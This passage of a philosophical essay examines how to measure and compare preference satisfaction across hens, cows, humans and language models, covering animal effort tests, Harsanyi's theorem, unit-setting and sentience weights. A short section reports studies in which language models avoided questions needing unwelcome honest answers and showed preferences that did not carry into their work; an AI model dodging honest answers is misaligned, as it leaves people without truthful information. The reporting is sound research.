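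If we set aside the view that agency is enough for moral status, attributing objectives to a thermostat is harmless as long as the evidence justifies an s of exactly 0, because the thermostat then adds nothing to W. There are so many thermostats that even a tiny positive s for each could add up.

The weight helps less with beings that are clearly sentient. A human body regulates its temperature, blood sugar and pupil width much as a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room. Since our human has an s of 1, these goals would enter his match at full weight unless something else excluded them, and a sum meant to represent his life would partly represent his physiology. The felt and joint readings exclude most of these goals because he doesn't know he is pursuing them.

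A sentient chess program might act to win while its feelings depended on something else, such as how long a game lasted. A positive s would mean that the program's objectives count, but we still wouldn't know whether winning is one of them.

### Choice and effort tests in animals

Animal welfare researchers face a milder version of this problem. The simplest method is a choice test, which offers an animal two or more options and records where it goes and how long it stays. *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* explains that this is not enough because a choice shows how the animal ranks the options but not how much it values them. A hen that prefers litter to wire may care a great deal or hardly at all, and she may dislike both.

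Effort tests measure how hard an animal will work to get something. In *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*, ten dairy cows had to push open a weighted gate to reach a mechanical brush, fresh feed or an empty space. To take part, each cow first had to open the gate with 7 kilograms attached. The researchers then added weight until no cow would push it open, and so found the most weight each cow would push. The effort cows made to reach the empty space shows how much they wanted simply to get through the gate.

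von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017), in *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, found that cows worked at least as hard to get out to pasture as to get to fresh feed. The result is of some practical importance, since fewer than 5% of the 10 million lactating cows in the United States have pasture in the grazing season. The cows worked hardest in the evening, and earlier research had found that they typically choose to stay indoors during the day. A choice test at noon could therefore have suggested that cows do not care about pasture.

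Researchers usually judge how much something matters to an animal by comparing it with food. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* argues that working for something doesn't by itself show that it matters to the animal, and recommends comparing it with something that plainly does. But the value of food changes with hunger. According to *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, experiments by Savory and colleagues found that the parent birds of meat chickens, when kept on restricted rations, were 3.6 times as motivated for food as fully fed birds that had then gone 72 hours without eating. The experiments measured motivation by how often the birds would peck a key for food. Hungry birds peck more in any case, so the extra pecks may have been an expression of hunger rather than an effort to get food. Other researchers have used obstacles that look less like feeding, such as water that the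 birds must wade through, which hens dislike.

An animal's past experience also matters in working out what it wants. A 2025 review, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, describes experiments in which mink pushed weighted doors to reach feed, toys, a nest box or a bath large enough to swim in. The mink had never had access to open water, and they were given two days to explore everything before the tests. It is hard to tell whether they already wanted to swim or came to want it during those two days.

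Effort tests still seem the best evidence we have of what a hen wants. They rely on the assumption that she works harder for what she wants more, which rules out the reversed preferences that behaviour alone can't exclude. They don't give m directly. We can rank a cow's options by how much weight she will push on a gate to reach each one, but this doesn't establish where zero lies on her scale or put her on the same scale as a hen.

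### Stated and revealed preferences in language models

Language models can report their preferences, so researchers can compare the reports with what the models do. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han borrowed economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. They counted the principles a model gives in answer to general questions as stated preferences, and its decisions in concrete cases as revealed preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that these cases, such as a runaway trolley, were hypothetical too.

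Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, which offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, like converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of output. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and nearly all of them most preferred questions about the subjects models write about without direction.

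More capable models were also more consistent, in that their choices formed fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. Some of this came from models that tended to choose the option in a particular position. Without the most biased models the correlation was −0.60, and for a set of occupational tasks it fell to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues remove position bias when they estimate what a model prefers, but leave it in when they measure coherence. Both decisions are defensible, and they show Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since somebody has to decide whether choosing the first option is a preference or a mistake.

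A model can choose consistently between outcomes without its preferences motivating anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving a number of lives in one country or another. Rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each would fund. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked high beat those for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

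The models could do better work, since entries written after an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Consequences sometimes mattered too. Entries for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Still, if a hen always chose litter over wire but would not push a gate to get it, we would doubt that litter was much of an objective.

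Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, ran a test closer to the cow's gate. Three Claude models explored four virtual rooms of letters. One room's letters covered topics the model had said it liked, and the other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, the liked-topics room cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room cost 2. In others, the model earned 2 coins for entering the liked-topics room and 20 for entering the criticism room.

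| Average letters read per session, favourite room / criticism room | Free | Favourite costs more | Criticism pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |

Opus 4 kept to its stated preference under both conditions, though only narrowly in the second. Sonnet 4 gave up its preference when criticism earned more coins, as did Sonnet 3.7, which had shown hardly any preference to begin with. The coins had no use, and the models often miscounted them or got stuck in loops, so it is unclear what it means that a model gave up its preference to earn more of them. Tagliabue and Dung think the models' words and behaviour agree enough for preference satisfaction to be a possible measure of welfare in some models, but they remain uncertain whether they measured welfare at all.

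How closely a model's stated values match its decisions can also depend on which answers the researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with rankings from their decisions in dilemmas. For one Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions. When models could also answer the dilemmas this way, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The forced choices may have created preferences where there were none.

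Even a clear choice can come from a false belief rather than an unusual preference. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a method for separating a model's factual errors from its preferences by eliciting its beliefs and combining them with an estimate of its utilities. This specifies part of the planner, provided that the model acts on the beliefs it reports.

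### When one being has several answers

"What a being wants" can mean at least four things, and the phrase would remain ambiguous even if we had a perfect test for each. Hedonic states are feelings of pleasure or displeasure. Felt desires, such as cravings and fears, pull attention towards something or away from it. Belief-like preferences are judgements that one thing is better than another. Choice-based preferences are what the being chooses or would choose.

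Felt desire, pleasure, belief about what is better, and choice can conflict. A man trying to give up smoking might crave a cigarette, no longer enjoy them, believe he would be better off without one, and light one anyway. Scored from −1 to 1, smoking it gets 1 for felt desire, 0 for pleasure, −1 for belief and 1 for choice. W takes a single m. Averaging the four scores with equal weights gives 0.25, but different weights could give a different result. He would probably want his belief to count for more, but that is itself a belief-like preference.

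Using only one type leaves some beings out. Counting only judgements about value might exclude hens, which presumably have feelings and cravings but may not make such judgements, while counting only feelings would exclude Chalmers's Vulcans. Choices are the easiest to observe, in both hens and language models, but they may matter least in themselves. If a being had no feelings about its plans and did not believe that they mattered, it would not obviously lose anything if we stopped it from carrying them out.

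One could instead treat the smoker as several subjects who share a body, one for each type of welfare. Each subject would have its own m and its own s in W. Unless they shared his weight of 1, he would count for more than one human because his types of welfare conflict.

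## Comparing satisfaction between different beings

Even if every being had exactly one set of objectives and we knew them all, we could not compute W, because different beings' preferences have no common unit.

### Utilities without units

Economists often measure how much someone wants something by the risks she would take to get it. Take two beings, A and B, and four options, w, x, y and z. A likes w best and likes y and z least, so we can give w a utility of 1 and the other two a utility of 0. To place x, we offer her a choice between x for certain and a gamble that gives w with probability p and z otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.05, x gets a utility of 0.05. Suppose the same procedure gives B the numbers in the lower row:

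| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. She can rank any two gambles (completeness), and her rankings form no cycles (transitivity). No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (continuity). Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers (independence).

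But we chose the 1 and the 0. If u describes somebody's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Changing b doesn't affect how the options rank as long as the same beings exist in every option, because adding 5 to all of A's utilities adds 5 to every total. Changing a can reverse the ranking. Currently w has a total of 1 and x has 1.05, but multiplying A's utilities by 10, which changes none of her choices, makes the totals 10 and 1.5.

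A sum of satisfaction across beings has no meaning until somebody sets the units. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes a 1957 passage in which R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to find out how their units are related.

W has this problem too, even though m runs from −1 to 1 for everyone. That range is itself a choice of unit, which the weight has to correct where it is wrong. Halving a being's weight has exactly the same effect as halving its utilities, so nobody can say whether a weight of 0.3 is too high for a hen without knowing the unit of the utilities it multiplies.

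### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities in the first place. It concerns gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts, and it has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences over the gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. The preferences of society, or of an impartial planner, meet them too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

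It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ + c

If two gambles give everyone the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Social utility therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. The dependence must be linear, because replacing an outcome with a 50% chance of it, and z otherwise, halves both each individual's gain over z and society's. If we also assume that society prefers anything that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

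This is a surprisingly strong result from premises that do not involve addition, but it does not provide the weights. If we multiply A's utilities by 10, A's weight becomes a tenth as large. The theorem also starts with a social ranking and shows that some set of weights describes it, whereas someone designing W has no social ranking and wants the weights in order to produce one.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise about society. Suppose society is indifferent between w, which gives A everything she wants and B nothing, and y, which does the reverse. Tossing a coin to choose between w and y seems fairer than picking w, since it gives both people a chance. But independence requires society to be indifferent between the coin toss and w. Harsanyi replied that ethics is not exempt from the rules of rational choice, which will not persuade someone who thinks fairness is a good reason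 to break those rules.

The premise about individuals is also doubtful. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people's values may be incommensurable, which would leave their rankings incomplete, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Completeness is even less plausible for a hen, who would need to rank gambles over worlds that differ only in who won an election. Filling the gaps by calling her indifferent may misdescribe her, because an indifferent being would prefer either option once it was slightly improved, and a being with no ranking of the two might not.

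### Is it a sum of welfare?

Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed it in 1991. They granted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Its utilities represent choices under risk, and the premises don't imply that they measure welfare.

Suppose that welfare is a real quantity and that two beings are risk-averse about it, so that the utility representing their choices between gambles is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives them welfare levels of 16 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4. If the social ranking adds their utilities with equal weights, it treats the policies as equally good, since 4 + 0 = 2 + 2. But total welfare is 16 under the first policy and 8 under the second, so a utilitarian would prefer the first, and the social ranking does not rank policies by total welfare.

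Harsanyi's defenders can answer that we have no measure of welfare apart from the trade-offs people make, and that choices under risk are the clearest trade-offs. A defender of W can't give this answer, because m is supposed to be a separate measure of how things are going for a being. If a hen's choices under risk followed the square root of her match, Harsanyi's theorem would support adding up the square roots, whereas W adds up the matches.

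Caradonna and Raines address the objection by looking for a common unit of utility. They begin with people who consume two goods and whose utility is the amount of the first good plus some function of the second. An extra unit of the first good raises any person's utility by exactly 1, whatever else they have, so it can serve as the "outside thing". They then generalise from a good to any family of changes to the state of the world whose sizes add, so that a change of size t followed by one of size t′ amounts to a change of size t + t′. Utilities count as comparable if there is a single family of this kind in which every change of size t raises everybody's utility by t.

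This turns out to be quite restrictive. For groups with sufficiently varied preferences over gambles, every sum of comparable utilities is one of three functions that economists already used, or a simple combination of them. One is Harsanyi's sum. Another is relative utilitarianism, which sets each individual's range to 1 before adding. The last is the Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together everyone's gains over a baseline. (Multiplying gains ranks options in the same way as adding their logarithms.)

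So von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, or their logarithms, are essentially the only ones that can share a unit in this sense. This answers the complaint that Harsanyi picked them arbitrarily. Sen's objection still stands if welfare is something felt, since Caradonna and Raines do not claim to measure what anyone experiences. The result also does not select a unit. Where several are available, they say the choice requires further economic or normative considerations.

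### Setting the units

The choice of unit can change the decision even with two beings and four options. A's and B's utilities each have a range of 1 already, so relative utilitarianism adds them without rescaling. Another method rescales each being's utilities to have a standard deviation of 1 across the options, which accounts for how they are spread between the extremes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defended this method in 2020 as the one that gives each party an equal say. It divides A's utilities by their standard deviation, about 0.426, and B's by theirs, 0.5.

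| Method | w | x | y | z | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range set to 1, then add | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 | x |
| Standard deviation set to 1, then add | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2 | 0 | w |
| Multiply gains over z | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | x |

A cares about little except w, so her utilities are less spread out than B's, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges hers more. This outweighs the slight advantage x had.

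Options that nobody would pick can also change the result. Suppose we add a fifth option that is worth 0 to A and −1 to B. B's range is now 2, so rescaling it to 1 halves the differences between options for B, and the method that selected x now selects w. The standard deviation depends on how we count options. If we split w into two versions that are equally good for A and equally bad for B, the standard deviations become 0.48 and 0.49, and x now wins by 2.14 to 2.07. An AI system that maximised a sum of this kind could reverse its decision merely because it had described one option in more detail.

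Multiplying each being's gain over a baseline avoids the problem of units, since making A's utilities ten times larger makes every product ten times larger and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. This method selects x because x is the only option that gives both beings anything. But it requires a baseline that nobody falls below. If two caged hens were both worse off than the baseline, the product of their losses would be positive, as if both had gained.

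The simplest way to compare satisfaction is with a questionnaire. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) treats life satisfaction as a cardinal and comparable measure, like income, and cites some empirical evidence for this. Survey respondents judged the social value of an extra unit of life satisfaction for someone starting at each of seven levels, from 3 to 9. Their answers can show how much priority the public would give the worse off, but only if one person's 7 means the same as another's. Giving everyone the same questionnaire does not ensure this, and the method excludes animals such as hens, which cannot answer one.

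### Hausman's argument

Some philosophers take these difficulties to show that preference satisfaction is the wrong thing to compare. The best-known case for this is Daniel Hausman's, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). It runs roughly as follows:

1. If welfare is preference satisfaction, then to compare two beings' welfare is to compare how well satisfied their preferences are.
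2. The only thing relevant to that is how high the actual outcome stands in each being's own ranking.
3. So everyone at the top of their own ranking is equally well off, and so is everyone at the bottom, and we should score each being from 0 to 1 in between.
4. Comparisons made in this way are not credible as comparisons of welfare.
5. So welfare is not preference satisfaction.

The scoring rule is close to how W already uses m, except that it runs from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. It is hard to accept for the same reason, since it ranks the man who wants only hot tea above the woman with ten deep aims.

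One reply is to reject the second step. Stronger felt desires take up more of a being's attention. If a being is so hungry that it can attend to nothing else, this seems relevant to how much it wants food, and we might be able to measure the effect in different beings. This reply has two problems. A person's considered judgement that her work matters may take up little of her attention, and it would then count for little. Attention may also be relative to the being, since complete absorption in a small mind may not equal complete absorption in a large one.

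Another reply is to accept the rule as a measure of satisfaction and use the weights to correct for how much is at stake between the top and the bottom of a being's ranking. In W, s could make this correction. But then comparisons between beings would depend almost entirely on s, which must come from something other than preferences. Some rankings may also have no top. If someone would always like another year of life, with no limit to how much better things could get, no finite outcome should get a score of 1.

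### Extended preferences

In 1953 Harsanyi proposed another way to link the scales, by asking which society a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. She must then compare being A in one situation with being B in another, taking on each one's tastes as well as their circumstances. Philosophers call such preferences extended preferences. If they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a single utility function covers both A's positions and B's, which determines how to convert between A's scale and B's.

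People who know all the facts may still disagree about whose position is better. A monk and a banker who imagine living the same two lives, for example, might rank them differently. Harsanyi thought such disagreements would disappear if the positions were described fully enough. The descriptions could include whatever causes the monk and the banker to differ, such as upbringing or temperament, and he expected everyone to have the same preferences over positions described this way. John Broome replied in 1993 that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. The monk can consider a life that includes a banker's upbringing, but his own upbringing still shapes his preference about that life.

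In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2018), Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman say they think extended preferences make better sense than critics had supposed, and that someone can in principle have a preference about being another person with that other person's tastes. But they object that this does not rescue the preference view. Depending on how its defenders fill in the details, the theory will conflict with ordinary preference satisfaction, give too few comparisons, or take on other odd and unattractive commitments.

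The monk and the banker illustrate the first two problems. If we used the monk's extended preferences as the scale, they might rank the banker's quiet evenings above his deals, even though the banker prefers the deals. We could require everyone to defer to the banker about his own life, but we still couldn't compare his evenings with somebody else's. If we counted only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, we would leave out most of those we need. Matthew Adler has defended a version that accepts such gaps, and a policymaker may be able to work with them. But W is a sum, so it can't be calculated without a number for every being.

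One could also combine the conflicting extended preferences into one set. Greaves and Lederman found in a companion paper that this leads to a problem like the one in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommended giving up Arrow's condition that the ranking of two positions should depend only on how people rank those two. This may be the best option, but then whether a hen is worse off than a human could depend on how people rank a third position.

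### Beings with few options in common

Extended preferences are particularly hard to apply to hens. A hen presumably has no view about whether she would rather be a human, so humans would have to judge for her how her satisfaction compares with theirs, by imagining a life none of them has lived.

The other methods have trouble too, since a human and a hen care about few of the same things. Suppose there are 100 possible worlds that differ mainly in human affairs. The human gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The hen notices only whether her cage has litter, so she gives 1 to the single world where it does and 0 to the other 99. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1. Once we set both to 1, the difference between his best and worst worlds is worth 2, and her litter is worth about 10. If we add 100 more worlds without litter, and he again likes half of them, her litter rises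 to about 14. Equalizing standard deviations was supposed to give everyone an equal say, but it gives far more to beings who are indifferent to nearly everything.

Setting the range to 1 avoids this result but requires defining a best and a worst state for each species. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, give the example of dairy cows. If the best and worst states come from today's high-yielding breeds, a cow's condition may look acceptable compared with what such cows can attain, which makes the case for a hardier breed look weaker.

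In *Toward a theory of ecosystem well-being*, Fleurbaey and Leppanen (2021) argue against dividing well-being by each species' own capacities, and in favour of considering individuals' preferences and what each species specialises in. For instance, a solitary animal does not suffer from having no friends, so an assessment that marked it down for this would be measuring how human it is. They also examined how comparisons between species differ from comparisons within one. According to a Paris School of Economics summary (2021), the main lesson is that the two kinds of comparison do not differ in nature.

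This seems right, but it is not entirely reassuring. When we compare two people's satisfaction, we usually rely on their similar brains, similar behaviour and shared language. A hen shares no language with us and is much less like us. The logical problem is the same, and we may have stopped noticing it between people, but we have much less evidence for comparing a person with a hen.

Caradonna and Raines's approach does not strictly need a good that both beings want, because a single change can affect each of them differently. We could define one unit as a spoonful of coffee for the human together with a minute of dust-bathing for the hen. If each amount always adds the same to its recipient's utility, the two utilities have a common unit. But we could just as well pair the spoonful of coffee with two minutes of dust-bathing, which would halve the hen's utilities, so choosing the amounts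 already sets the exchange rate we were trying to find.

### Animals in economists' welfare functions

Economists have begun to include animals in welfare functions. In *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, Budolfson and Spears argue that economists usually leave animals out partly because of prejudice, and increasingly because they lack good methods for putting animals and humans on one scale. One way around this problem is to count animals only to the extent that humans care about them.

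Fleurbaey and Van der Linden (2021), in *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare*, use a model in which each human consumes a private good, and a public good represents the welfare of other species. They prove that a social evaluator cannot both be egalitarian towards humans and always respect preferences that all humans share.

An example with invented numbers shows how these aims can conflict. Ann would give up 5 units of consumption to raise animal welfare from low to high, while Bob would give up only 1.

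| | Animal welfare | Ann's consumption | Bob's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | low | 10 | 8 |
| Q | low | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| P′ | high | 5 | 7 |
| Q′ | high | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Ann and Bob are both indifferent between P and P′, and between Q and Q′. An egalitarian prefers Q to P, and P′ to Q′, because each preferred option moves consumption from the richer person to the poorer one. If society also respects the shared indifference, then Q is better than P, P is as good as P′, P′ is better than Q′, and Q′ is as good as Q, which implies that Q is better than itself.

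Fleurbaey and Van der Linden's proposed solution is to respect unanimous preferences only when doing so does not lower the welfare of other species. They also find that egalitarianism and unanimity together give a form of dictatorship to the humans who care most about other species. In the online appendix, they define what it means to care more or less about other species by ranking preferences as more or less "speciesist". They base this ranking on the slopes of indifference curves, which show how people trade their own consumption against the public good.

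Dusel and Wieck class the model as human-centred because animals enter it through human altruism. The restriction on unanimity goes a little beyond altruism, since it can protect other species even when every human would accept a loss to them. But the model doesn't help to set a unit for W, because it treats the welfare of all other species as one good and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a hen's gain is larger than a human's loss.

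Other economists have tried to count the animals' interests directly. Dusel and Wieck's review of 73 publications describes several methods, one of which uses feed as the unit. If a hen gives up a certain amount of feed for access to litter, the market price of that feed puts a monetary value on the litter. This resembles the gate tests with cows, but the economists' versions are theoretical frameworks that don't yet use such experimental results. The value would depend on how hungry the hen was and on the price of grain, which has little to do with the hen. Even among humans, valuing everyone's utility in money doesn't guarantee a common unit. Caradonna and Raines give an example in which two tax reforms raise the same revenue, but adding up money values ranks them in the opposite order from adding up comparable utilities.

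Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, set out a general formula and describe it as tentative, since no theory of welfare functions for several species is broadly accepted. For each animal, it computes

moral weight × g(utility potential × standardised utility)

and adds the results to a similar sum for humans. Standardised utility runs over the same range for every species. Utility potential corrects for the possibility that 0.4 on a pig's scale is a more intense experience than 0.4 on a chicken's, much as a welfare range would. Moral weight is how much society chooses to care about equal amounts of utility in different species. The function g can give priority to animals who are badly off.

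W's single weight, f(s), combines moral weight and utility potential. If g leaves its input unchanged, the two factors multiply, so combining them makes no difference to the total. But if g is the square root, which gives some priority to the worse off, a moral weight of 0.25 cuts an animal's contribution to a quarter, while a utility potential of 0.25 cuts it only to a half. Anyone adding priority for the worse off to W would therefore have to decide whether a hen's low s means that she feels less or that she matters less.

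Espinosa and Treich also asked 1,526 French people in 2023 how much weight public decisions should give to the suffering of an animal such as a cow, compared with an equal amount of human suffering. Equal weight was chosen by 41.6%, and another 21.6% gave the animal more weight, which Espinosa and Treich find implausible. In an earlier Swedish survey by Olof Johansson-Stenman, 49.3% chose equal weight and only 3.2% chose more. When the French respondents compared a cow with a chicken, 88.2% wanted equal suffering to count equally.

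If the answers are sincere, they suggest that many people would give a hen the same moral weight as a human. But we can't use them to choose the hen's number in W, because the questions stipulated equal amounts of suffering, so respondents never had to judge how many hens on bare wire suffer as much as one person with a toothache.

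## Sentience as a weight

W leaves the comparison between the hens and the toothache to s, but people use "sentience weight" for at least four different quantities. Suppose someone gives a hen an s of 0.3. That could express any of these judgements:

- **Probability of sentience:** there is a 30% chance that she feels anything, and if she does, she can feel as much as a human.
- **Degree of consciousness:** she is certainly conscious, but less so than a human.
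- **Welfare range:** the gap between the best and worst she can feel is 0.3 of the human gap.
- **Moral status:** she can feel as much as a human, but the same amount of welfare counts for 0.3 as much when it is hers.

All four make our caged hen contribute −0.225 to W, but they are no longer interchangeable once anything else in the situation changes. If 0.3 is a welfare range, a thousand hens that are each as badly off as a hen can be suffer as much as 300 humans who are as badly off as a human can be. If 0.3 is a probability, there is a 30% chance that the hens suffer as much as a thousand such humans and a 70% chance that they don't suffer at all, because hens are presumably either all sentient or all not. The expected total is the same, but a risk-averse person would treat the two cases differently.

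Research also affects them differently. The probability reflects our ignorance rather than a property of the hen, so a good enough experiment could move it close to 0 or 1, but no experiment could establish her moral status.

Probability of sentience, welfare range and moral status can all apply to the same animal, in which case we multiply them. If a hen is 90% likely to be sentient, has a welfare range of 0.4 and has half of a human's moral status, her weight is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. Arguments about small animals often focus on the probability of sentience. One participant in the online debate *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* would rather assume that every animal is sentient and put the research effort into welfare ranges. That seems sensible, because we could be sure that shrimp feel pain and still have no idea whether a million of them feel more pain than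 one pig.

### Equal consideration and graded status

Under Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, equal interests count equally, whoever has them. Shelly Kagan rejects this principle in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). He thinks beings with more developed mental capacities have higher moral status, so a given amount of welfare counts for more in a person than in a mouse.

One of Kagan's arguments starts from the popular idea that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Even a very good mouse life contains much less welfare than an ordinary human life. If mice had the same status as people, we would apparently have to give them priority over nearly every human, which Kagan finds unbelievable. Giving mice lower status would avoid this, but so would judging how badly off a mouse is by what is possible for mice. The argument also doesn't apply to a plain sum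 like W, which gives the worse off no priority.

Graded status has its own problems. Humans also differ in their mental capacities, so Kagan needs a further principle to avoid giving people with severe cognitive disabilities the same status as animals. He suggests that it matters whether an individual could have been a person. The view also implies that beings with much greater capacities than ours could have a higher status than we do.

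Chalmers combines the two approaches. He thinks every conscious being has moral status, but that the degree may depend on how complex the being's mind is. He argues that his Vulcans have moral status because it would be monstrous to kill one just to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, although a rainforest has no moral status and matters because of what it does for beings that do. W treats rainforests the same way.

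### Counting intensity twice

A welfare range is a suitable weight for m as W defines it. But if someone measures the hen's frustration by how intense it feels, in a unit shared with humans, the result already includes her welfare range. If her range is 0.3 and she is halfway to her worst, the result is 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15. Multiplying this by s applies the range a second time and gives −0.045.

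Over a life of eighteen months, the hen would then contribute −0.0675 instead of −0.225, and it would take 712 hens instead of 214 to cancel the human's 48. A follower of Kagan could defend a second factor as a judgement about status, but would still need a reason to think that a hen's status equals her range.

Many published weights for animals already include the probability that the animal is sentient. Discounting one of these weights again because the animal, such as a shrimp, might feel nothing counts that possibility twice.

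### Does consciousness come in degrees?

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argue against a single scale of consciousness. People often assume such a scale when they rank a human above a hen, and a hen above a shrimp. The paper's main cases are states such as sleep, anaesthesia and the aftermath of brain damage, which neurologists often rank by level. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen think these states differ along several dimensions, including which contents can enter consciousness and how far a person can use them to think and act. A dreamer may have vivid experiences but little control over her behaviour, and there may be no answer to whether she is more or less conscious than a confused patient who can follow simple instructions.

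Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton take a similar approach to other species in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020). They propose five dimensions: the richness of perception, the richness of evaluation (which covers good and bad feelings), unity at a time, continuity over time, and awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. Perceptual richness also differs between a single animal's senses. Each species would have a profile, and it may not be possible to rank two profiles. One could still compute a single s from a profile, but only by deciding how much each dimension counts relative to the others, such as unity relative to the richness of smell.

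In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), Andrew Lee defends the idea that one being can be more conscious than another. A common objection is that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a creature. But this doesn't rule out degrees, just as the fact that a line is either straight or curved doesn't stop some curved lines from being more curved than others. Lee finds the best-known objections unconvincing and argues that most theories of consciousness imply degrees, though he thinks the answer depends on which theory is correct.

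Even if he is right, W probably should not use them. Someone with a migraine in a dark, quiet room has less varied experiences than she would have at a street party, but she is suffering much more. More consciousness means more welfare, or more suffering, only if it makes feelings more intense, and a welfare range already measures intensity.

### Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project

The most thorough attempt to estimate welfare ranges is the Moral Weight Project, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities began in 2021 under the philosopher Bob Fischer. It compares humans with 11 farmed species. The project converts its estimates into moral weights by assuming hedonism and unitarianism, its name for the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally.

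The top of the human range is the average welfare of an average human in full health, which is presumably a good deal lower than the most intense pleasure a person can feel. The project chose this definition so it could express animal welfare in disability-adjusted life years, the unit health economists use for lost years of healthy life.

Suppose a hen's welfare range is 10% of a human's, and moving her out of a cage raises her welfare from −0.5 to −0.25, where 0 is neutral and −1 is her worst. The move is worth 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 healthy human years for every year she lives. This assumes that ranges extend equally far above and below zero. If a human's welfare ranged from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −9 to 1, her range would still be 10% of the human's, but the same move would take her from −4.5 to −2.25 and be worth 2.25 ÷ 50 = 0.045. W builds in this assumption for every being, because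 m always runs from −1 to 1.

No instrument measures how intense a hen's pain is, so the researchers started from theories about what good and bad feelings do for an animal. Feelings may mark information as important, let animals compare options on a common scale, or help them learn. The researchers then searched the scientific literature for more than 100 traits that might indicate differences in these functions. Examples include parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to switch to a new response when the old one stops bringing a reward.

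Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the project turned the traits into numbers:

1. Reviewers judged whether each species has each trait. "Likely yes" meant a probability between 0.75 and 1, "lean yes" between 0.5 and 0.75, and so on down. The program treated a trait as absent if nobody knew.
2. In each of 10,000 simulations, the program drew a probability from the relevant interval and then decided at random whether the species had the trait.
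3. It added up the traits, giving those that the team was confident about five times the weight of the others.
4. Eight models converted the totals into welfare ranges by comparing them with a human who has every trait.
5. The program adjusted the ranges for the 28% chance that flicker-fusion frequency matters. This is the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady, and it may indicate how much an animal experiences per second.
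6. It multiplied the results by the probability that the species is sentient.

The choice of model in step 4 matters a great deal. If a hen had 60% of the human total, a model that simply compares totals would give her a range of 0.6, while one that cubes them would give 0.216. Another model divides traits related to feeling by traits related to thinking. The final mixture gave equal weight to the eight models and a ninth, in which an animal's range is its number of neurons as a fraction of a human's.

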